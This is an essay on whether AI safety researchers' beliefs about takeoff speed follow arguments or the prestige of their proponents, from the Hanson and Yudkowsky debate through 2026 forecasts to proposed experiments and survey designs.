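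weight on others = (overall belief − independent impression) / (others' view − independent impression)

Suppose someone's independent impression is 40 percent, she thinks the people she trusts would say 20 percent, and she ends up at 30 percent. She has given their view half the weight. But the independent figure may already include other people's opinions, as the respondent who doubted having had an inside view shows. This measure is therefore more likely to understate deference than to overstate it, and it will work best with newcomers who have not yet absorbed the community's views.

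Asking people why they changed their minds would have prevented anyone from mistaking the worried group's drop to 20 percent for a victory for the sceptics. Asking for an objection as well makes it harder for people to pass off a borrowed conclusion as their own, although a diligent follower can learn the objections too. If respondents name a person as their reason, the survey should ask whom that person relies on.

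Answers about what would change someone's mind are especially useful because researchers can check them later. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 30 percent chance and says that a particular test result, which she thinks is 40 percent likely, would lower her estimate to 15 percent. To be consistent, she should raise her estimate to 40 percent if the result does not occur, since 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30. If the result does occur and she stays at 30 percent, it probably mattered less to her than she thought. The survey could also ask what her estimate would be if the three people she trusts most moved to 60 percent without giving a reason. If she later moves when they do, but not when the evidence she named appears, that would be better evidence that she defers to them than anything she says about her independence.

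## Takeoff speeds: what moved opinion?

People in AI safety have argued about takeoff since at least 2008, and most of the important arguments came from people the community already admired. Nobody regularly polled the community on takeoff using the same question, so the size of any overall shift in opinion is unknown. The evidence is limited to forum comments, one small poll, a set of interviews and a few forecasters' published numbers.

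### The 2008 debate and Bostrom's book

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind, because each improvement an AI made to its own design would make it better at finding the next. He also argued that a modest change in brain design had produced an enormous change in ability, since human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have science and cities.

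Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations scattered across many firms, which copy one another and trade. A project with a slight lead would therefore struggle to outgrow everyone else combined. He still expected growth to speed up sharply. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow dozens of times faster or more, and another jump of that size would make world output double within months. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the change would happen in one place or across the whole economy.

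The only before-and-after vote count from those years comes from a second debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the lead could have switched without anyone changing their mind. The voters were also the firm's guests, not members of the AI safety community.

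Many people who later expected a fast takeoff had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. If they had no earlier view on takeoff, neither his arguments nor his standing changed their minds, and they shifted the community's average opinion only by joining it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the case a more general form in 2014:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI / difficulty of improving it

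Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, the effort going into that work grows with its ability. Progress then accelerates unless further improvements get harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought a takeoff, once it began, would probably be explosive.

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon after it came out, and Bill Gates did so the following year. Neither was known for studying the question, so a reader who became more confident because of them was probably responding to prestige they had earned in other fields. But most people who bought the book on their advice could also read Bostrom's reasons. The best evidence would come from readers who already knew the arguments from Yudkowsky's blog posts. Nobody recorded whether those readers changed their views when an Oxford philosopher restated the case, but if they did, his standing or his clearer presentation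 must have had some effect.

### The essays of 2018

Christiano's 2018 essay relied on the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished thing, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. If both are true, weaker systems will have changed the world before the most powerful one exists. Christiano thought this reasoning had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

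Paul Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the AI that came just before a very powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the next step would be abrupt. He answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will work directly on making AI useful. On self-improvement, he argued similarly that a weaker AI will already be improving itself, only more slowly. AI Impacts published its own review at about the same time and also found the usual arguments for an abrupt jump weak.

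Some readers described how the essay affected them. One moved towards expecting a gradual takeoff and credited the section on chimpanzees, which pointed out something they hadn't noticed before, that evolution wasn't optimising chimpanzees for general intelligence. We would expect someone persuaded by an argument to name a step that was new to them, as this reader did. Christiano's name may have helped make that step convincing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

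Another reader moved away from Christiano's view, because they already knew his opinion and had expected an essay that took so much effort to be more convincing. Christiano accepted the logic, saying that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his reasons. He hoped that their own impressions would still move towards his, while they gave less weight to the fact that he disagreed with them.

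The two effects can move a reader's overall belief in opposite directions. Suppose her independent impression of fast takeoff is 70 percent, Christiano's figure is 30 percent, and she gives his view half the weight, which puts her overall belief at 50 percent. His essay lowers her independent impression to 60 percent, but it also disappoints her, so she now gives his view only a fifth of the weight. Her overall belief rises to 54 percent. A survey of overall beliefs would record a shift towards fast takeoff, even though the essay's argument made fast takeoff seem less likely to her.

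MIRI's main replies were short. Soares thought the argument about sudden jumps missed the central disagreement, which was whether progress would come from existing systems improving or from new systems that improve much faster from the start. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It showed no enormous jump during training, but its designers had rebuilt the earlier AlphaGo into a system that learned faster. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she already used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it, so some of the dispute was about what the word meant.

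Another commenter argued that a takeoff could be abrupt in practice even if progress was smooth. If ability grew tenfold every two months, a project two months behind its rival would have a system only a tenth as capable. A reading group similarly complained that Christiano's definition mixed together how fast takeoff happens, how smooth it is, and whether one project pulls ahead. Someone could accept his case for smooth progress and still expect one company to end up in control.

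The same reading group offered faster methods of matrix multiplication as an example of a few insights making a hopeless problem easy. Christiano replied that the best-known of these, Strassen's algorithm, was slower than the textbook method for every matrix that computers could handle in the 1970s, and that the gains remained small for decades. Anyone with some knowledge of computing could check that answer without trusting him. Exchanges like this are the best evidence that some people were weighing the arguments, but they leave out the many people who read without commenting.

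### A year without a rebuttal

In 2019, fourteen months after the essays appeared, a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were. The user had found none that were convincing, longer than a comment or by an established researcher. The longer the essays went without such a rebuttal, the less weight the user gave to the possibility that proponents of fast takeoff were right.

Silence can be evidence, depending on why people are silent. Suppose proponents with a good rebuttal had a 60 percent chance of publishing it by then, and those without one had a 10 percent chance of publishing something equally impressive. Silence is then 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as likely if they had no good rebuttal. If they were very busy, the chances might be 15 and 5 percent, and the ratio would be only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. A MIRI staff member gave the second kind of explanation in the thread, saying that MIRI's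 researchers had other priorities and that their view had many parts to explain. The staff member did not want anyone to take their silence for agreement.

One commenter basically accepted the arguments for slow takeoff but had not fully updated towards it, because many people still expected a fast takeoff. We know that deference affected this belief because the commenter said so. The deference also doesn't fit the usual story about prestige, since it held the commenter back from a conclusion that Christiano had made popular.

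The same commenter already assumed a gradual takeoff in their research, because they had no model of their own that predicted a fast one. A study of publications would therefore have counted them as fully convinced, even though a survey of their overall beliefs would have found some remaining doubt.

If many people were in this position, we could easily misread a later shift. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent impression of 25 percent for fast takeoff but say 40 percent out of respect for those who disagree. A few prominent holdouts then change sides, and everyone else drops to 30. The arguments would have persuaded everyone else years before, and the leaders would only have removed a reason for caution, but the community would seem to have followed its leaders without any new argument. We can't tell from one comment how common this was, but it is a reason not to assume that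 people who move after a leader have never examined the question.

### The 2021 debate and its poll

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky argued with Christiano at length. Yudkowsky listed cases in which progress had surprised people, including nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo. Christiano disputed several of these. He forecast by looking at how results had grown with effort in the past, checking how much effort people were now adding, and extending the trend.

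A reader posted a survey in the comments, asking others to place themselves on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky) before and after reading. The 35 answers moved towards Yudkowsky:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 |
| Median | 5 | 7 |

The mean rating moved by 0.86 points, about a tenth of the scale. If individual changes had a standard deviation of two points, chance would produce an average shift that large only about once in a hundred samples. The result is probably not noise, but the respondents were an unusual group. They had read the third instalment of a long series, gone on to the comments and followed a link, and people who enjoy MIRI's way of reasoning were more likely to get that far. Because the form was linked in the comments, some may also have given their "before" rating from memory.

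There was no control group either. A second group could have read the same conversation without the speakers' names, or an equally long one in which Christiano did most of the arguing. The second comparison matters because people often move towards the side that gives more arguments, whoever is speaking, and one reader complained that Christiano had made almost none while Yudkowsky had made many. Christiano had spent much of the conversation looking for a prediction the two could bet on.

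Yudkowsky's prestige could also have produced the shift, particularly among readers of MIRI's conversations. But those readers already knew his name and his position, so if his fame moved them, it should have affected their first rating. It could have affected the second only by making his arguments seem better as they read. Experiments on reviewers have measured this effect of names on judgement.

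Several commenters also objected that readers should have known a long case for fast takeoff was coming, so they should have become more convinced only if it was better than they expected. One commenter said a careful reader's independent impression might move towards Yudkowsky while their overall belief moved away from him. Another thought most people don't allow for arguments they haven't heard yet, and so predictably move towards whatever they have just read. The survey asked for a single rating, so it can't separate independent impressions from overall beliefs.

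A commenter who mostly sided with Yudkowsky had found his arguments familiar and less persuasive than they could have been. After seeing the poll results, the commenter became more inclined to think the arguments were better than they had seemed. This update is sensible if the 35 respondents judged the text for themselves. If they were impressed by Yudkowsky's name, the commenter was indirectly deferring to him.

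At least one group of readers moved away from slow takeoff when Yudkowsky replied. This result also counts against the idea that opinion drifted steadily towards slow takeoff after 2018.

### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model for calculating takeoff speed. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. In the model, progress depends on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster.

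If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's own contribution raises that growth to a hundredfold a year after two years, takeoff lasts three years. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

This result partly supports both sides. Davidson's model has no sudden jump, as Christiano would expect, but a three-year takeoff would leave governments very little time.

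A model like Davidson's makes deference easier to detect in principle, because someone who has worked through it should be able to say which assumption they would change and how that would affect the estimate. A reader who remembers only "about three years" has probably deferred to Davidson. The estimate also came from a major funder, so people who hoped for grants had a reason to learn the assumptions behind it. I know of no survey that asked people for their takeoff estimates before and after the model appeared, so I can only guess at its effect on the community.

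### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Interviews from August and September 2025 show more clearly how people's surroundings relate to their opinions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities, other firms and nonprofits. They define an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace until it no longer needs human help. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

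Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected large obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with truly original ideas. One doctoral student thought this would be especially hard to fix, because nobody can reliably predict which ideas will transform a field.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had seen earlier objections fail at close range, and one thought that first-hand experience of the pace of progress explained much of the difference. Their leaders also encouraged discussion of these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that strong believers leave universities for the companies, and that the companies need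 to impress investors.

Evidence, deference, fear of ridicule and a composition effect could therefore each produce the same divide. Views among the four researchers who had left leading companies were mixed. If inside evidence fully explained the divide, one might expect them to still share their former colleagues' views, unless the evidence had changed since they left. But people who doubt a company's outlook are more likely to leave it, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

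The study has other limits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the topic. The team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One person developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. The team interviewed each participant only once, so the study describes a difference between groups, not a change of mind.

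Many participants said in advance what would change their minds. Several pointed to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and one said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". If any of these participants later shortened their timelines because the trend continued, they could reasonably claim to have followed the evidence, since they had named it before knowing the result.

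### Twenty-two names on one paper

A year later, in September 2026, the argument about self-improvement gained unusually eminent supporters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson.

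The paper contains evidence that nobody had in 2008 or 2014. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August 2026.

The paper also expresses Bostrom's balance between effort and difficulty as a quantity, r, that researchers can estimate. It is usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, and r is 1.5. Doubling the total research then makes the workforce 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 2/2.8, or 71 percent,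 of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take about eight and a half and the one after that six. With an r of 0.8, progress would slow, and each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They also say progress could be slower because experiments might need ever more computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they say that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

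The 22 signatories' opinions are not independent. The estimates of r come from a single analysis by two other researchers, so an error there would mislead all the signatories. Much of the evidence about automation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of the signatories work at those companies. Some of the most famous signatories were already known to be worried, so someone who had deferred to Hinton or Bengio for years should have changed their mind very little on seeing those names again.

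If a better study puts r below 1, readers who were persuaded by the reasoning should become less confident in an explosion. Readers who were persuaded by the names might not care much about such a study. They might also be more confident than the paper warrants, because they remember that Hinton expects an explosion but forget the obstacles. Nobody has published a survey showing which kind of reader is more common.

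### November 2026

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had been publishing their numbers all year, so they are something like a very small panel. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some reasons for their forecasts that an outsider could check against public data, such as a shorter doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete (4 months instead of 5.5, in Kokotajlo's case). Other reasons relied more on judgement. Kokotajlo had cut the task length he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

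Three months later they changed dramatically. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation that drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

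The endorsements followed almost at once. On Friday, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. On Monday, Christiano began three evenings of public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He opened by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). On Tuesday, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts in which they all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

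Suppose that someone had surveyed the community on 4 November and again on 11 November, and found that the average probability of a takeoff within two years had risen by 20 points. The result would be one number with two unknown parts:

change in opinion = effect of the evidence + effect of the endorsements

The evidence could account for any share of the 20 points, from none to all, because nearly everyone who heard about METR's findings that week also heard what Cotra, Christiano or the AI Futures Project thought.

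Surveying people every day would not separate the influence of arguments from that of prestige. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even a reader who changed their view on Thursday, before any famous person had commented, was therefore partly taking METR's word. The endorsements also contained reasoning. Lifland and colleagues published results from several forecasting methods, which readers could accept or reject regardless of who had written them.

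We would also expect this order of events if nobody deferred. Experts who follow the field closely read such a report first, work out what it implies and publish within days. Other people take longer to reach the same conclusion from the same report, so their opinions would change later even if they ignored the experts.

The experts had also influenced one another. Cotra works at METR, though she had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report. She thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and they published their forecasts four days later. One of their methods was a simple model by Davidson, who had signed the September paper with Hinton. Treating Cotra, the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Hinton as four separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence and reasoning more than once.

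Individual cases are more informative than the timing. METR's own investigators are the clearest candidates for having updated on evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they had not expected substantial acceleration. They had seen the data, and they can't have been deferring to a report they had not yet written. Mowshowitz himself updated only slightly, because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for a new model had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

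The AI Futures Project is a harder case. One of its methods extrapolated Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated, and produced a forecast of late 2027 without using METR's estimate. Chan and colleagues had quoted figures of this kind in September, so the forecasters could probably have done much of that calculation before November. They may have been waiting for METR to confirm the company's account, which would be a form of deference. But they had last updated their forecast in August and planned to do so only quarterly, so they may just not have got round to it.

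Some readers saw the evidence and an endorsement in the same post. Häggström (2026) starts *Crunch time is now more than ever* with Anthropic's figures on automation, then quotes Cotra as one of the commentators best placed to understand them.

Christiano's statements offer slightly better evidence. In Mowshowitz's account of the following week, Christiano's predictions are one of two prominent reactions to METR's report. But according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he had already warned in September, on joining OpenAI's board, of "a meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration would lead to an irreversible loss of control very soon. If his standing alone were enough to change the community's opinions, they should have begun to change then. Accounts of widespread revision date from November, which suggests that METR's findings added something his standing had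 not. The inference is weak, because he gave no probabilities in his September statement but did in his November appearances, when he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1.

His warning also complicates the labels people have used since 2018. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled within a single year, there might be no complete four-year doubling beforehand, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test. Someone who adopted slow takeoff because Christiano believed in it, and who now adopts his forecast, could end up on the fast-takeoff side by continuing to follow him. Someone who accepted his argument in 2018 could reach the same forecast and still think the argument was right about AI research, because weaker systems were writing most of the companies' code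 before anything more powerful existed.

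## Studies that could separate argument from prestige

Someone who accepts Christiano's argument and someone who defers to him may give the same forecasts for years. Researchers can tell them apart only when the argument changes and his opinion does not, or vice versa. Researchers can create such a case in an experiment, or prepare to record one when it happens.

### Why it is not enough to watch opinions change

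If famous people's views spread furthest, it may be because their views are better. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) recounts how a committee rejected a manuscript as the work of a crank when Lord Rayleigh's name was missing, then found merit in it after learning that the eminent physicist had written it. But a name can be informative. If reviewers of internet standards had been lenient with high-status authors, those authors' approved documents should have turned out worse than other people's. Instead, they got more citations from other standards writers and about as many from patents and journal articles. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that readers could infer something about quality from the names, but nobody can run the same check on takeoff forecasts until a takeoff happens.

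People also seek out others who are like them. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine parents asking their son Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, or because a shared love of danger had made them friends. Someone who knows only who jumped and who was friends with whom can't tell which explanation is right. Similarly, Christiano's writing may attract people who already distrust stories of sudden leaps in AI and would have come to expect a slow takeoff even if they had never read him.

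Followers name leaders as influences, and leaders rarely name followers back. If followers' opinions also track leaders' earlier opinions more closely than the reverse, that does not prove that leaders influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas tested this inference on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. The difference still pointed towards influence in about 77 percent of the networks, when chance alone should have given half. This happened because the people whom others named differed from the people naming them in a trait that the analysis did not include.

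Groups cause a further difficulty, which Manski (1993) named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Suppose the staff of one organisation put the probability of fast takeoff at 30 percent on average, and the staff of another put it at 60. The average at someone's workplace then predicts their view well, but it would do so even if colleagues never spoke, because it is calculated from their views. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which one causes the other to move. Comparing people's views with their group's earlier average helps only if the researcher already knows how long influence takes to work.

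Leaders and followers also see the same news, as they did in November 2026. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. In Shalizi and Thomas's example, Ian and Joey both jump off a bridge because it is collapsing.

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a famous name, so none of these differences can explain the result. Without an experiment, they need what *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) calls excluded variation, meaning something that changes what people hear from others but affects their opinions in no other way. The day of the week was supposed to do this in the study of weekend invitations.

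### One argument under different names

The most direct study would show readers an unpublished argument about takeoff under randomly assigned author names, some famous and some not. Each reader would give a probability for the argument's conclusion before and after reading it. If prestige matters, readers should change their probabilities more when the name is famous.

In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2019) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements. Each statement carried the name of a mainstream source, the name of a less mainstream one, or no name. Replacing the mainstream name with the less mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and removing the name lowered it by more than a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82 percent of participants said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.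 Javdani and Chang told participants who saw no names that the sources had been left out so that they would judge the content. This may have made those participants more critical, which may explain part of the drop in agreement when names were removed.

If the economists had been using names as information, changing the name should have affected how confident they felt, and should have affected specialists differently from everyone else. Javdani and Chang found neither effect. They did find that the effect of a name depended on the reader's politics, and concluded that the economists were biased. That is plausible, although economists with different politics may sincerely disagree about which sources are reliable.

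A takeoff study could test this more directly by putting a deliberate mistake in some copies. If readers missed the mistake more often when the copy carried a famous name, they would be relying on the name when they could have checked the reasoning. Just under 100 readers per name would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 40 percent in the share who noticed the mistake.

The main weakness of this design is that every participant has to read the text, so it doesn't measure how prestige affects what people choose to read. A single reading may also have little in common with following someone's work for ten years.

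### When a famous person repeats an argument or changes sides

Sometimes an obscure author makes an argument and a famous one repeats it later. A study could track the opinions of people who had read the original. If arguments drive opinion, these readers should change their views after the original and not change them again when the famous author repeats it. If prestige drives opinion, they should change their views after the repetition. Studying only these readers also prevents the famous author's larger audience from affecting the result.

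However, famous people choose which arguments to repeat, and they may choose the best. Weissburg and colleagues faced the same problem, because the curators they studied might have been sharing better papers. To correct for this, they took the shared papers' lead in citations and subtracted those papers' lead in reviewers' scores, which the curators' posts should not have affected. Suppose 60 percent of the arguments that a famous person repeated became widely accepted, compared with 35 percent of similar arguments that nobody famous repeated. Suppose also that judges who did not know who wrote the arguments had earlier rated 55 percent of the repeated ones as above average, and 45 percent of the others. Quality would then account for 10 of the 25 points, leaving 15 for the endorsement. The subtraction is valid only if quality affects acceptance and the judges' ratings by the same amount.

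When a famous person changes sides without giving reasons, people who rely on arguments should barely change their views, while people who rely on that person should follow. Such cases are rare because prominent members of the community nearly always explain themselves. Followers may also reasonably suspect that the person knows something they don't, especially if the person works at an AI company or in government.

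Shared news is still a problem here, but leaders could help by privately recording their probabilities every month. If followers changed their views after the leader's private change but before its announcement, they were probably reacting to the same evidence. If they changed only after the announcement, influence would be more likely, unless the evidence had taken longer to reach them. Shalizi and Thomas describe another partial remedy, measuring how closely people's behaviour tracks that of someone similar who can't have influenced them. Researchers could estimate how much agreement to expect without any influence by comparing followers with a like-minded thinker whose opinions they have never heard.

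### When an argument fails, and whether believers understand it

The reverse case is one where an argument fails but its famous supporters keep their conclusion. Suppose new research showed that r, the measure of how quickly AI could speed up its own improvement, was well below 1. People who had relied on the higher estimates should become less confident in an intelligence explosion, while those who had relied on Hinton or Bengio should wait to see what the two men say.

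Researchers would have to ask each person how much an argument mattered to her before it is refuted. Someone who says it raised her confidence in the conclusion from 50 to 75 percent should return to 50 percent when the argument fails. Without an earlier record, she could say that she had always had other reasons, and she might believe it. Many people do have several reasons, which is the main weakness of this design. They may also dispute the refutation, and a good refutation may take years to arrive.

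The fifth design tests whether believers understand the argument for their view. Researchers would ask them to state that argument and the best objection to it, and graders who did not know their opinions would score the answers. If arguments drive opinion, most believers should do well. If prestige does, many should be able to name the people who hold the view but not give the reasons for it. Since a follower can memorise a summary, the test should also change a premise and ask, for example, whether Christiano's argument would still work if only one company could afford to build advanced AI. Someone who has learned only the conclusion will probably struggle with this question, because working out an answer requires understanding the role of competition in the argument.

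People who once checked an argument may score badly because they have forgotten it. A high score does not rule out deference, since the names in Javdani and Chang's experiment affected specialists about as much as other economists.

| Design | Prediction if arguments drive opinion | Prediction if prestige drives opinion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same unpublished argument, random names | Readers move equally under every name | Readers move further under a famous name | Leaves out what people choose to read |
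| 2. Obscure author first, famous author later | Earlier readers moved at first reading and do not move again | Earlier readers move when the famous author repeats it | Famous people may pick the best arguments |
| 3. Famous person reverses without reasons | Little change | Followers change sides too | Rare, and may hint at hidden evidence |
| 4. Argument refuted | People who relied on it move | They wait for its famous supporters to move | People have other reasons or reject the refutation |
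| 5. Test of understanding | Most believers can explain the argument and an objection | Many can name only its supporters | Followers can learn reasons, and others forget them |

### How many readers the experiment needs

The first design gives the clearest evidence about cause, but it needs many participants. For a comparison of two names, the number is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)²

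The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, which limits how often chance would look like an effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. If people's probabilities of fast takeoff have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers need 2 × 7.84 × 625/25, or 392, people per group to detect a difference of 5 points between names.

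Five points is a sensible target. The economists' responses differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be about 6 points on this scale. Soares's evening at Harvard raised the average estimate by only 3 points among people who already knew the arguments well.

Asking for a probability before the reading lets researchers run the experiment with far fewer people. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answer explains 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variation in the later one, so researchers need only 36 percent as many people, or about 141 per group.

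That is 282 people in a field whose organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Nielsen and colleagues emailed 95,317 scientists for their experiment on university names, and only about 7 percent of those with working addresses completed it. The same response rate from 1,100 people would give 77 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. AE Studio's 125 respondents would be enough to detect one of about 7.5 points. Researchers could recruit more forum users, but the result would be weaker evidence about the people who run organisations and award grants.

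The field is too small to answer more ambitious questions, such as whether a famous name matters less once readers have the full argument. Testing that would require four versions of the text, with and without the argument under each name. Researchers would need about 1,130 people to detect a 5-point difference between the name's effect with the argument and its effect without it, which is more than the field's full-time staff in 2025.

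Researchers could collect more data from each participant by using several arguments, as Javdani and Chang did with their 15 statements. If each person read four arguments on separate questions, and their reaction to one was unrelated to their reactions to the others, about 70 people could provide as much information as 282 people reading one argument each. But people who see several famous names in a row may guess the purpose of the study. Nielsen and colleagues gave each scientist only one abstract, partly to make the affiliation less noticeable.

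### Keeping names hidden in a small community

Many readers would recognise Yudkowsky's prose without his name. An editor could rewrite the argument in a neutral style, and researchers could ask readers who saw no name to guess the author. If many guess correctly, the unnamed version is not a fair comparison. Rewriting may also remove some of what makes the author persuasive, such as a good example or an air of certainty.

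False attributions are another problem because participants may recognize them. Fewer than a dozen participants wrote to Javdani and Chang to point out an invented attribution, but the statements in that study were obscure. People in AI safety know what their leading figures think and can message them to ask. A false attribution could also do harm. If people believed that Christiano had issued a new warning, they might repeat it or change their plans before learning the truth. Nielsen and colleagues told participants on the last page that the affiliations were fictitious, and used data only from people who had reached that page. That would not help anyone whom a participant had already told.

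Researchers can avoid false attribution by having a famous and an unknown person write the argument together, then showing each reader only one of their names, as in the experiment with the Nobel laureate. Readers still aren't told that there is a coauthor.

Participants will also talk to one another. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) compares such spillovers to fertiliser that leaches from one plot into the next. If a quarter of the people who saw the unknown name learned about the famous author before answering, a 5-point effect would shrink to 3.75 points, and the experiment would need about 500 people instead of 282. A deadline of a day or two would limit these conversations. Researchers could instead show the same name to everyone in an office, but colleagues tend to respond alike, so the experiment would need more participants. With ten people per office and a correlation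 of 0.1 between colleagues' responses, it would need 1.9 times as many.

### Why researchers should commit to a plan first

Critics of AI safety would like to show that its members follow a few gurus, while many members would like to show that they follow arguments. Researchers running these studies may belong to the community or depend on its funders. They would also have many choices to make after seeing the data, such as who counts as famous, whether to measure belief changes in points or odds, and whether to leave out readers who guessed the author.

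Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can see whether they changed the plan. Nielsen and colleagues registered their plan in September 2019, began collecting data the next month and later reported two departures from it. Someone free to choose among their 36 comparisons afterwards could have reported only that political scientists were biased against prestigious universities, or only that public health researchers were less interested in work from lower-status universities outside the United States than from lower-status American ones.

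The plan should also define what counts as no effect. A small study that finds no difference is only weak evidence that there is none, so researchers should name the largest effect they would consider unimportant and test whether the real effect is smaller. If the true effect of a name is zero, showing that it is below 5 points would take about 154 people per group. It would help if a critic and a defender of the community wrote the plan together and each said beforehand which result would change their mind.

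### A panel that is ready in advance

The second, third and fourth designs depend on knowing what people believed before an event that nobody can schedule, so researchers need a standing panel that they survey regularly.

About 350 members of the community would leave enough for the experiment on names if a fifth of them dropped out. At the $2,000 a year that LEAP's experts can earn, they would cost up to $700,000 annually. A parallel group of machine-learning researchers outside the community would provide the comparison needed to allow for public evidence. Each month, members would record:

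- their probability of a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, both as an independent impression and after considering other people's views;
- their main reasons, and what their probability would be if each one failed;
- what they had read or heard on the subject, and when;
- whose judgement they rely on most.

Adding these questions to LEAP might be easier than starting a new survey. Members may guess at what they read, and could leave out the conversation that persuaded them. But a list they make within a month is likely to be more accurate than one they make a year later.

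The organisers should spread the survey over the month and choose at random who answers on which day. People who answered just before an endorsement would then be comparable to those who answered just after. With 300 active members, about 70 would answer each week, and the difference between two weeks' averages would have a margin of error of about 5 points. For two single days, the margin would be about 13 points. Even this panel could therefore not have separated the effect of METR's report from that of the endorsement Cotra published the next day.

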